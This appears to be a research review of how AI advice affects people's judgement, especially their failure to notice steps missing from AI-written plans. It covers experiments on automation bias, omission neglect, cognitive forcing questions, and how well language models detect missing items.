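AI help can leave people's overall accuracy almost unchanged while making them worse at the questions where the AI needs correcting. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 416 people's answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true, whether an AI was being deceptive or whether a robot's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers scored the most common answer.

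Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time and people with its help were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy only went from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people improved by 7.3 percentage points on the questions that Sonnet got right. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and wrong on 34.7%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out:

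(0.653 × 7.3) − (0.347 × 16.1) ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 percentage points

A second kind of help had a similar effect. Google's Gemini split each question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, although overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people had little to do but review its work.

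When Sonnet's top answer was wrong, people rarely chose the correct one, even if it was also on Sonnet's list. The researchers checked this in two of the eight sets of questions. People who picked from the list chose the correct answer only 11% of the time in one set and 16% in the other, which is worse than choosing at random from three. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so whatever led Sonnet to the wrong answer may also have made it convincing to them.

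The robot plans are closest to everyday advice. People correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans when working alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. However, they were judging whether a plan was dangerous, and a safe plan can still lack a step.

We can't be sure that the AI help caused any of these differences. The researchers collected the answers for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't confirm that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

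### Do people overestimate how well they did with AI?

AI help often improves people's work, but people then overestimate how good it is. The second of two experiments in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* compared people who solved 20 logic problems with ChatGPT to people who solved them alone. On average, the ChatGPT group got 13.3 right but believed they had got 17.1 right.

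But the people who worked alone got 9.7 right and believed they had got 13.6 right. The ChatGPT users scored higher, but both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems. The two groups were also about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. ChatGPT had seemed to make overestimation worse in the first experiment, but that experiment compared ChatGPT users with people from an older study, who had no bonus for judging their scores accurately.

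In both experiments, people who said they understood the technical side of AI better tended to overestimate their scores more, though the relationship was weak. Knowing about AI may therefore not protect people much from overestimating how well they did.

Programmers can also overestimate their work whether or not they use AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), programmers wrote security code for two tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and knew the researchers would check its security. Nobody's code was fully secure, yet most people were confident that theirs was. On one task, only three people without AI and one with it said their code was insecure. On the other, five people without AI and two with it said so.

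The programmers apparently didn't know some of the requirements, much as a first-time camper doesn't know that campsites need booking. AI didn't create this problem, so comparing people's confidence in an AI plan with the plan's quality isn't enough to show that the AI made them overconfident. A study also needs to estimate how confident they would have been in a plan of their own.

### When AI advice helps, or people use too little of it

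Overreliance isn't universal. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in the UK and US on decisions designed to bring out common biases. In one scenario, they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that the local library was offering a better room for free. The library was the better choice whether they had already paid the hotel $300 or only a $30 deposit.

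People without AI were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel if they had paid the larger amount. Among people who had to consult a chatbot first, the gap was 16 points. The chatbot also made people less likely to abandon a good taxi route because of one unlucky trip and made their estimates depend less on a random number they had just seen.

The chatbot made one bias worse. Some people choosing a magazine subscription saw a decoy, an obviously poor offer that makes a similar, better offer look attractive. The chatbot identified the decoy but then recommended the offer that the decoy was meant to promote.

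One weakness of these results is that 30% of the people who had to consult the chatbot dropped out, compared with 6% of those without one. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI.

Other research shows that people often give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate (about 0.33 on the weight-of-advice scale), when going halfway would be more accurate. But people in those studies usually have their own estimate before they see the advice, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to plan a dinner may not have started a plan.

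AI can also help people check things thoroughly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 6% more accurate on average and over 25% faster, with no sign that they missed more of what they were looking for. They had to make a decision on each of a fixed set of requirements, so they couldn't skip one just because the AI hadn't mentioned it.

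### When an automated aid gives no alert

Research on cockpits and medical software offers a closer parallel to missing steps. People who use an automated aid sometimes miss an event because the aid didn't alert them to it. Researchers call this an omission error, and call following a wrong instruction a commission error. Both terms describe what the person does, whereas an omitted step is a gap in the advice. If a dinner plan leaves out the invitations and the host therefore invites nobody, the plan has an omitted step and the host has made an omission error.

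Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that told them when to respond and what to press. Of 100 events, the aid gave the right instruction for 88, no alert for six and a wrong instruction for six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

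| Average number handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events where the aid gave no alert | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The results match those of *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no alert, while students without one missed only 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The students could therefore notice nearly all of these events without an aid, and having one made them miss many.

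Overall, the students still did better with the aid. It raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on each event it got right and lowered it by about 38 points on each event it missed, but correct alerts were far more common than missed ones. In the event-planning experiments, plans made with the aid were also more complete overall but included fewer of the deleted steps.

Too much trust doesn't seem to explain the students' mistakes. They thought the aid alerted them to 81% of events, when it actually alerted them to 94%. Similarly, in the second event-planning experiment, people with more confidence in the AI were no less likely to include the deleted steps.

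Radiologists can have the same problem. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, discuss software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They found that it reduced some radiologists' errors on some X-rays but increased other radiologists' errors on other X-rays, even though it should only help, because the radiologist still examines the whole image. Earlier studies had found that the software helped or made no difference on average, but an average can hide these opposite effects.

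These effects occurred even among radiologists who said they distrusted the software, so Alberdi and colleagues argue that complacency is too simple an explanation. A radiologist might search less of the image, or might see a faint shadow and decide it can't be serious because the software didn't mark it. Similarly, a host with a plan might not think beyond the list, or might think of something else and dismiss it because it isn't listed.

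Experience may not solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that beginners and experts become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

### Which findings carry over to missing steps?

The clearest common finding is that people do worse with help than without it on the particular points where the help fails:

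| Experiment | How the AI or aid failed | Success without it | Success with it | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, fifth car choice | Often gave a wrong measurement | 93% | 47% | 49% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no money at stake | Nearly always gave a wrong answer | 27.5% | 9.2% | 67% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's errors | Was wrong when it answered alone | 36.7% | 20.6% | 44% |
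| Skitka, events with no alert | Gave no alert | 97% | 59% | 39% |
| Colombatto and colleagues, second experiment | Left out steps | 24.68% | 17.92% | 27% |

The two smallest drops occurred when the AI or aid left something out. The tasks are too different for this to prove much, but the flight simulator allows a fairer comparison because the same students faced both kinds of failure. They followed about 65% of the wrong instructions and missed 41% of the events with no alert. Wrong advice may do more damage because it contradicts the right answer, whereas a missing step doesn't conflict with people's own ideas. For example, a host who always starts by messaging friends can still do so when the plan doesn't mention it.

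Remedies for wrong answers carry over less well to missing steps. Spatharioti and colleagues could colour a doubtful measurement red, but if a plan leaves out invitations, there is no text to highlight. Every line in the plan could be correct and marked green, which might even make it look more complete. Paying people for accuracy helped in the film experiments partly because they asked the AI less often, which is a poor remedy when the advice is mostly useful.

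Missing steps in a dinner plan are also harder to check for. The car buyers could ask about the 4Runner again, the students could look at the gauges, and the radiologists had the whole X-ray in front of them. A host has no particular claim to check. They can ask a chatbot whether the plan is missing anything, but otherwise they must rely on knowing what a dinner needs.

Knowledge of the task may matter more than experience with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They fixed 28 of the 71 non-obvious defects in its work. People who rated themselves as better at Python, a programming language, supervised the agent more effectively, but those with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing defects.

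## Why are missing steps hard to notice, and what makes it harder?

A missing step leaves nothing on the page to check, so a reader has to think of transport to notice that a camping plan omits it. This suggests missing steps are harder to notice than false statements, though direct comparisons seem to be rare and don't all agree.

The physicians Fox and colleagues describe caught omissions about as often as objective errors, but readers in *Critical or Compliant?* seldom noticed missing steps. Ghosh and colleagues planted missing, misordered and unnecessary steps in AI-written plans, so their data might show which kind of flaw reviewers catch most often.

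### Four possible explanations

People may judge a plan by what it includes and not consider what it lacks, a tendency called **omission neglect**. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) had 171 students read four comments about a bicycle, covering either its cornering, comfort, frame and styling or its components, warranty, weight and ride. After taking the comments away, the researchers asked the students to list the features that matter most in any bicycle. On average, the students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they had not.

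So the comments changed the students' idea of what matters in a bicycle. Similarly, someone who reads a camping plan about tents, food and first aid may judge it on those topics alone and find it very good. But every student read some comments before making a list, so the experiment can't show whether reading about the frame made people less likely to think of the brakes, or only more likely to think of the frame.

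*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that people fail to notice missing information, rather than noticing it and deciding that it doesn't matter. In one experiment, students read an advertisement for a holiday in Cancun that listed five features. Students in a neutral mood rated their likelihood of choosing the holiday at 5.9 out of 7 on average, but the average was 4.7 among those in the same mood who first rated four features that the advertisement had left out. The second group evidently cared about the missing features once they thought of them, although being asked about those features may have made them seem more important.

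Readers may also assume that a helpful adviser would have mentioned anything important. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this fully explains their results. Students who knew a lot about bicycles showed no reliable preference for the features they had read about, and the researchers see no reason why only novices would expect the comments to be relevant. But novices may well depend more on that assumption because they know less about the subject.

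Animals and people learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence, which is called the feature-positive effect. Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury reported experiments around 1970 in which pigeons learned to peck at a display when a small dot on it signalled food, and to ignore the display when it had no dot. When the missing dot was the signal for food, they mostly kept pecking at both displays. Adults have similar trouble with puzzles in which the clue is a missing symbol.

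A camper would probably notice an odd instruction, such as "pack a piano", much faster than a missing instruction about transport. But the effect concerns learning from many examples, so it applies less directly to a single plan. It mainly suggests that someone who has used several bad plans may struggle to work out that they all lacked the same step.

Seeing some items on a list can make the others harder to recall, an effect called part-list cueing. In an experiment John Brown published in 1968, people studied the names of 25 US states and then tried to recall all 50. They recalled fewer of the other 25 than people who had not studied any names. A camper who has just read about tents, food and first aid may likewise keep thinking of those and never think of transport. Planning isn't quite the same as recalling a list, though, and one step can also remind people of another. Reading "Reserve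 a campsite" might make someone wonder how to get there.

People who are given a finished plan may stop trying to think of their own. In the second event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, about a quarter of the plans from people who received advice followed it very closely, and copying the advice was much easier than writing a new plan.

The explanations make different predictions about how often people add transport to the camping plan:

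| Explanation | What happens to the reader | Likelihood of adding transport, compared with someone who saw no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Omission neglect | Judges the plan by the points it includes | About the same, if the reader still thinks through the trip |
| Feature-positive effect | Notices odd points more easily than missing ones | About the same, for the same reason |
| Part-list cueing | Keeps thinking of the points already listed | Lower, even for readers who write their own plan |
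| Reduced effort | Stops thinking of further steps | Lower, mainly for readers who copy the plan |

People with advice included fewer of the deleted steps than people without it. Part-list cueing and reduced effort readily explain this drop. Omission neglect and the feature-positive effect don't, though they can explain why the gaps in the advice didn't stand out.

Reduced effort looks like the better explanation, because copying alone could account for nearly all of the drop in both experiments. But the people who didn't copy may have been keener planners who would normally have included more of the deleted steps than average. If they only matched the average, reading the advice may have made some steps harder for them to think of too. Both explanations can also apply at once. Someone may stop planning because the plan looks complete, and it may look complete because nothing on the page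 points to the missing step.

### Does longer or smoother advice hide more?

Most experiments on the style of AI text use wrong answers rather than missing steps. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people a chatbot and ten logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another also saw a summary of its reasoning. A third group saw its full reasoning first and could then press a button to see the answer. The chatbot got five of the ten problems right.

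| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence in each answer matched whether it was right:

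Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong. A person who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, better than the average in any of the three groups.

People who saw the full reasoning solved fewer problems but thought they had done about as well as everyone else. The length of the text may not be the reason, because their reasoning came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5, and only they had to press a button for the answer.

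The comparison between the other two groups is fairer because they used the same model. The summary made people trust and enjoy the chatbot more, but it didn't help them solve problems or judge their own answers. Extra detail in a camping plan might similarly make it more convincing without making it more complete. But a longer plan has room for more of the necessary steps, so asking for a shorter one could easily make things worse.

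Fernandes and colleagues also looked at fluency, or how easily people can process a text. People's enjoyment of the chatbot helped explain why some formats led to more overestimation, while trust did not. They suggest that people may mistake a smooth experience for a good performance. But participants rated their enjoyment after finishing the problems, so thinking they had done well may have made them enjoy the chatbot more.

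### Lists, prose and tone

In their first experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly gave people the advice as either a list or prose, which could have shown whether people overlook more missing steps in a list. However, they don't report how the two formats compared. In the second experiment, everyone who got advice got it in bullet points.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. They planted a wrong calculation or premise in some solutions and asked 50 people to find the errors. They measured how often people reported an error in a correct solution (the false-alarm rate) and how often people picked out the step with the planted error (localisation accuracy).

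| Format | Liked it best | False-alarm rate | Localisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

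The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, but people found far fewer of the errors in it than in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Neatly organised advice may likewise appeal to people while making mistakes harder to find.

The false-alarm rates are much less certain, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the experiment and some of those solutions contained errors. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% could therefore come from about three people (for example, 2 of 26 compared with 5 of 24).

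None of the planted errors was an omission. Participants could label an error as a "missing reasoning step", but that option was always wrong. The results might differ for missing steps. If a plan announces five stages and the solution contains four, the format could make the gap easier to see, but a chatbot's camping plan usually has no separate outline to compare it with.

A conversational tone can make false advice more believable. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out an AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, according to a university news article by McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The article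 doesn't give the size of the effect.

Liao and Sundar tested false claims rather than omissions, but Sundar also suggests that conversational answers seem tailored to the person asking, which could make missing steps harder to notice. Someone who gets a friendly reply about "your trip with your friends" may assume the chatbot has considered how those friends will get there.

### Knowing the task, and remembering it

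Researchers have tested the effect of knowledge on omissions directly, although they used products rather than plans. In the bicycle experiment, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues gave the students a short test of bicycle knowledge and compared the features they listed:

| Knowledge of bicycles | Features listed from the comments they read | Features listed from the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Low (91 students) | 2.31 | 1.00 |
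| Moderate (62 students) | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High (18 students) | 2.22 | 1.78 |

All three groups listed about the same number of features from the comments they had read. The more knowledgeable students differed mainly in thinking of more features that the comments had left out. The top group had only 18 students, so we can't be sure that they had no bias. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people need to know a task to see what is missing from a plan for it.

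Knowledge may not help for long. In *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023) gave students a buying guide that explained eight important features of air conditioners. The students then chose between two models or put off the decision. The models' descriptions covered only four features, none of which were in the guide. Some students chose immediately after reading the guide, some chose a week later, and some never saw the guide.

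To measure whether students noticed that information was missing, the researchers asked them to divide 100 points of importance between the four features shown and "all other attributes":

| | Guide, then immediate choice (61 students) | Guide, then choice a week later (47 students) | No guide (61 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for "all other attributes" | 20.2 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| Confidence in the decision (1–9) | 5.18 | 6.87 | 5.80 |
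| Put off choosing | 49.2% | 29.8% | 45.9% |

A week after reading the guide, students gave the missing features no more weight than students who had never seen it, but were more confident than either of the other groups. So someone who read a camping guide last month may feel well prepared to judge a chatbot's plan but have forgotten most of what would help.

Reading the guide just beforehand helped, but not by much. Students who had done so still gave only about a fifth of the points to everything the descriptions left out, including all eight features they had been told were important.

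One weakness is that only 47 of the 90 students in the delayed group came back. They were similar to the others in age and other basic characteristics, but they may already have been more confident. An earlier experiment with 114 students choosing cable TV packages had similar results, but it also lost more than half of its delayed group.

### Mood, timing and experience with AI

Mantel and colleagues found that cheerful people were more sensitive to missing information. They ran four experiments with 476 people in total. In the holiday experiment, they put some students in a good mood with a word-association task that used words such as "joy" and "kittens". Others did the same task with neutral words such as "pencil".

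Among students who had not been asked about the missing features, those in a good mood were less keen on the holiday than those in a neutral mood (5.0 compared with 5.9 out of 7) and wanted more information (5.6 compared with 4.5). When they explained their decisions, 13 of 30 students in a good mood raised a concern or asked for more details, compared with 5 of 33 in a neutral mood. One student pointed out that the advertisement didn't mention food.

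Another experiment tested whether a good mood made people more critical in general. In it, 192 people considered a restaurant for a dinner with their boss and an important client. When the description was complete, mood had almost no effect on how likely they were to choose the restaurant (5.3 in a good mood and 5.2 in a neutral one). When the description left out important features, people in a good mood were less likely to choose it than people in a neutral mood (4.7 compared with 5.5).

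The pattern is consistent across the four experiments, but they all come from one team, and other research suggests that a good mood makes people rely more on mental shortcuts. The experiments are worth repeating before anyone concludes that people should plan trips when they are happy. The participants were also judging whether to buy something, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be of free advice.

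Timing may matter too. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people notice omissions more often when they are judging something in the near future, or thinking concretely rather than abstractly. Someone leaving on Friday may picture loading a car, and so be more likely to notice that the plan doesn't include one than someone planning an imaginary trip for an online study.

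It isn't clear whether experience with AI helps people notice missing steps, and two related findings don't show it either way. Colombatto and colleagues cite a survey of people who used AI at least weekly for work. Those who were more confident in their own abilities reported thinking more critically about its output, but such self-reports may be inaccurate. In the first event-planning experiment, frequent users copied slightly more than others.

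### Are some steps harder to miss?

People might notice when a plan lacks something essential. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that some features, such as price, are so important that people think of them even when no one mentions them. They didn't test this, because they included the price in one experiment on cars and told people to ignore it in another.

The holiday experiment suggests that people can overlook even an important omission. Mantel and colleagues left the price out of the advertisement, although price is one of the most important facts about a holiday. Students in a neutral mood still said they were very likely to choose the holiday, and only 5 of the 33 who explained their decision raised any concern or asked for more information. They may have assumed that price wasn't part of the exercise, since nobody had to pay.

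The event-planning experiments can't settle the question, because the researchers don't report a separate restoration rate for each step.

A missing step might also be easier to notice if later steps depend on it. Suppose a dinner plan leaves out sending invitations but later includes counting the replies. A careful reader may ask what the guests are replying to, but another may assume from the mention of replies that an earlier step covered the invitations.

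The camping plan gave readers little help of this kind. GPT-4's original version listed transport between reserving a campsite and preparing meals. When the researchers removed the transport step for the first experiment, the remaining steps still followed one another naturally, because people can plan meals without knowing who is driving.

Readers may also find it hard to tell which steps depend on which. Lim and colleagues asked people to pick the step in each solution that led most directly to the answer. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, even though the solutions averaged only about four steps. If people can't agree on which steps matter most when they can see all of them, they may not realise that a later step depends on a missing one.

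## What helps people find missing steps?

To help someone notice that a camping plan lacks transport, an aid must either get them to think of transport or suggest it outright. Many aids that researchers have tested direct attention to what the advice already contains, so they do neither.

### Asking questions about the plan's steps

Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of question as cognitive forcing functions. In the summer of 2025, 214 people in the UK and US each reviewed five plans that GPT-4o wrote for writing tasks, along with a draft based on each plan. They rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered their group's questions, rated them again and then wrote feedback.

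| Task | Fault in the plan |
|---|---|
| Library notice (a warm-up) | None |
| Report on reviews of an app | A wrong step: emphasise the positive reviews |
| Essay on importing medicines | None |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | A missing step: highlight follow-up action items |
| Summary of a news article about Anne Frank | Two unnecessary steps |

One group answered a question about assumptions by picking at least one step of the plan and identifying the assumptions behind it, either choosing from ready-made answers or writing their own. A second group answered a what-if question by choosing the most critical step and describing what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

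Both questions start from a step that is already in the plan, so nobody could choose the missing step as the most critical one. The assumptions question gave people a better chance of finding it, but partly because the ready-made answers included a hint. One of the answers for the council plan's last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness."

The gap was also easier to find than missing transport in a camping plan, because the request asked for "key decisions, discussions, and action items" and people could compare the plan with it. But the meeting transcript doesn't clearly assign anyone follow-up work, so a careful reader might have decided that there was nothing to add.

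### Did the questions work?

Ghosh and colleagues measured overreliance by how often people accepted a faulty plan. People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty plans least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often (p = .008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance. The experiment suggests that it works better than the what-if question, but doesn't show that either works better than no question.

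Even the difference between the two questions is less certain than the p value implies. The researchers report its size as Cramér's V, which depends on the chi-square statistic and the number of observations, N:

V = √(χ² / N)

With V = 0.19 and χ² = 10.25, N is about 284. The two groups together had 95 people, who each reviewed three faulty plans, making 285 answers. The test therefore evidently treated answers from the same person as independent. A V of 0.19 also means the gap between the groups was at most about 20 percentage points.

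In the raw data, the assumptions group gave accurate feedback most often, followed by the group with both questions, the control group and the what-if group. The researchers also analyzed accuracy with a mixed model, which accounted for repeated answers from the same person, and the order was reversed. In that model, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002).

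| Group | Adjusted accuracy, as published | Adjusted accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions question | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 42% | 58% |
| No question | 52% | 48% |
| What-if question | 58% | 42% |

A likely explanation is that right and wrong answers were swapped in the statistical model. That would also explain why its results show people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, when the raw results show the opposite. Ghosh and colleagues don't mention a coding error and describe the two analyses as consistent.

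If the coding is reversed, the odds ratio becomes 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, and the assumptions question looks quite useful. But the paper gives p = .33 for the same comparison with the control group after correction for multiple tests. Someone needs to rerun the analysis before anyone relies on the result.

Dropout could also have affected the results. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the groups started out equal, at least a quarter of the assumptions group left, and those who stayed may have been more patient reviewers.

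These results don't show whether the questions helped people find the missing step. Each kind of fault appeared in only one task, and the overreliance figures combine all three faults. The researchers say they didn't design the study to compare kinds of error. In their written results, they don't give an accuracy figure for the council task. They report only that people were generally less accurate on the three faulty plans than on the two sound ones.

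In interviews with 12 other people, such questions sent people back to the plan and often to the original task materials, which suggests one way the questions might help. Five of the 12 had read the draft before the plan, and three used the plan mainly for reference. In the council task, a reader who went back to the materials could discover that the mayor wanted action items, but the interviews didn't include that task.

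### Asking a chatbot to check the plan

A chatbot can suggest a step that the reader hasn't thought of, which a question about existing steps can't do. But language models are also much better at judging what is on the page than at finding what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could detect removed text. They generally did badly, and did worse when less was missing, so a chatbot may overlook a single step missing from a ten-step dinner plan.

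Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models to correct lists of words with the same meaning. They showed each model 240 lists in three versions, with each list complete, with two wrong words added, or with two correct words deleted. They also gave GPT-5.1 an easier task. It saw 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had to correct a list of the words that fit.

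| Model and type of list | Added words caught | Deleted words found | Words wrongly added to complete lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, same meaning | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 per list |
| Qwen2.5-14B, same meaning | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 per list |
| Qwen2.5-72B, same meaning | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 per list |
| GPT-5.1, same meaning | 85.8% | 56.9% | Some on 84% of lists |
| GPT-5.1, simple rule | 94.3% | 63.6% | Some on 54% of lists |

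Stronger models found more of the deleted words, but they also added words to complete lists. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. GPT-5.1's result for deleted words fell to 9 percentage points on the simple-rule lists, which could be due to chance, and to −27 points on the same-meaning lists. Its result for added words stayed clearly positive, at 30 and 20 points respectively.

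The correction seems to understate GPT-5.1's ability to find missing words. It compares how often the model found the particular words that were deleted with how often it added any word to a complete list, but a model adding words at random would rarely hit the right two. Some of the additions counted as wrong may also be synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks. Even so, a user can't conclude that a plan is incomplete just because a chatbot suggests another step, since it may well suggest one for a complete plan too.

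Reasoning before answering helps AI models with some lists. When GPT-5.1 wrote lists that follow a simple rule, turning on reasoning raised its score from 0.67 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. On a harder task, writing tests for computer programs, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but didn't improve GPT-5.1's. A dinner plan is probably more like the tests, because no simple rule generates everything a dinner needs. The successors to both models may do better.

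Asking again can also turn up more items. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write each list ten times and combined the results. The 7B model's combined lists included 55% of the correct words, up from 34%, but only 10% of the words it listed were correct, down from 19%. When the models filtered their own suggestions, the final lists were no better overall than their first attempts.

No checker, human or machine, can guarantee that an open-ended list is complete. Chen and colleagues show this by imagining a reviewer who can judge any item perfectly, but only if they think of it. Suppose two dinners are identical except that one needs invitations and the other doesn't, because the friends have already agreed to come. A reviewer who never thinks of invitations will judge both plans the same way and can't tell which one is incomplete.

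If people knew how many items to expect, they could tell that something was missing, such as when a recipe should have 12 ingredients but lists 11. They still wouldn't know which ingredient was missing. Counting also wouldn't help with advice on planning a dinner party, because nobody knows the correct number of steps.

### Making the list before reading the plan

In Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes, models did best when they listed the expected facts before checking for them. One method had a model make the list without seeing the note. The other combined listing and checking in a single prompt and let the model reason at greater length.

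Both methods still missed most omissions, but they rarely raised false alarms. To see why that matters, suppose that 20 out of 100 notes lack something (an invented figure) and apply the published rates:

| How the model checked the notes | Incomplete notes found, out of 20 | Complete notes wrongly flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 8 | 25 |
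| Scored accuracy and completeness eight times, then combined the scores | 2 | 5 |
| Listed the facts first, then checked each one | 5 | 2 |
| Listed and checked the facts in a single prompt | 7 | 5 |

The yes-or-no verdict found the most omissions, but about three-quarters of its warnings were wrong. Most warnings from the last two methods were right.

The list also can't be too long. Another method checked each note against about 62 facts and wrongly flagged 98.7% of the complete notes as incomplete, because no real note includes that many facts. A professional caterer's checklist could likewise flag complete advice for a home dinner party as missing steps.

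Someone with a camping plan could try something similar by starting a new conversation, asking a chatbot what a weekend's camping requires and comparing the answer with the plan. If they pasted in the plan first, the model might stick to what it contains. The results for medical notes make this worth trying, but a request for a camping plan, unlike a consultation transcript, doesn't contain all the facts the model must look for.

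### Writing your own list first

People could also write down their own steps before they ask for advice. If reading a plan makes it harder to think of other steps, or makes people stop trying, a list made beforehand should keep the ideas they would have had without the plan.

There is some evidence that making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion helps when the advice is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which such "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance on AI suggestions compared with ordinary explanations. One version asked people to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. People often disliked the most effective versions.

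People who write their own list before reading the advice, and keep everything on it, should do about as well as people without advice did in the second event-planning experiment. That would undo the harm from the advice and keep its extra detail, but they would still miss more than two of the three deleted steps on average.

Comparing their own list with the AI's might prompt people to think of more steps. Colombatto and colleagues didn't test this, because people didn't get advice on the event they had first planned alone.

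### Checklists, imagined failure and direct questions

A checklist from a reliable source can supply steps that neither the user nor the chatbot has thought of. The best-known evidence comes from surgery. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. But they compared patients before and after the change instead of randomly assigning hospitals to use the checklist. A later study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths.

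Surgical teams use a checklist to make sure they do what they already know the operation requires. A first-time camper may need one to learn what the trip requires, so a good camping checklist could help more. But it could also miss something unusual about the trip, such as a friend who uses a wheelchair.

People can also imagine that the plan has already failed and list the reasons, a technique the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem. A host might picture sitting alone at the table at eight o'clock and realise that they hadn't invited anyone. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins reported in 2010 that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. That could make people look harder for gaps, but they could also lose confidence without finding any.

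The what-if question that Ghosh and colleagues tested had the worst results of their four conditions, but this is weak evidence about how well premortems work. They asked what would happen if a listed step failed, which someone can answer without thinking beyond the list. In a premortem, people start from the failure of the whole event, so the reason they give can be something missing from the plan.

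Asking people in general terms whether anything is missing probably won't help much. In the fault-tree experiments, students hardly allowed for missing causes even after a warning.

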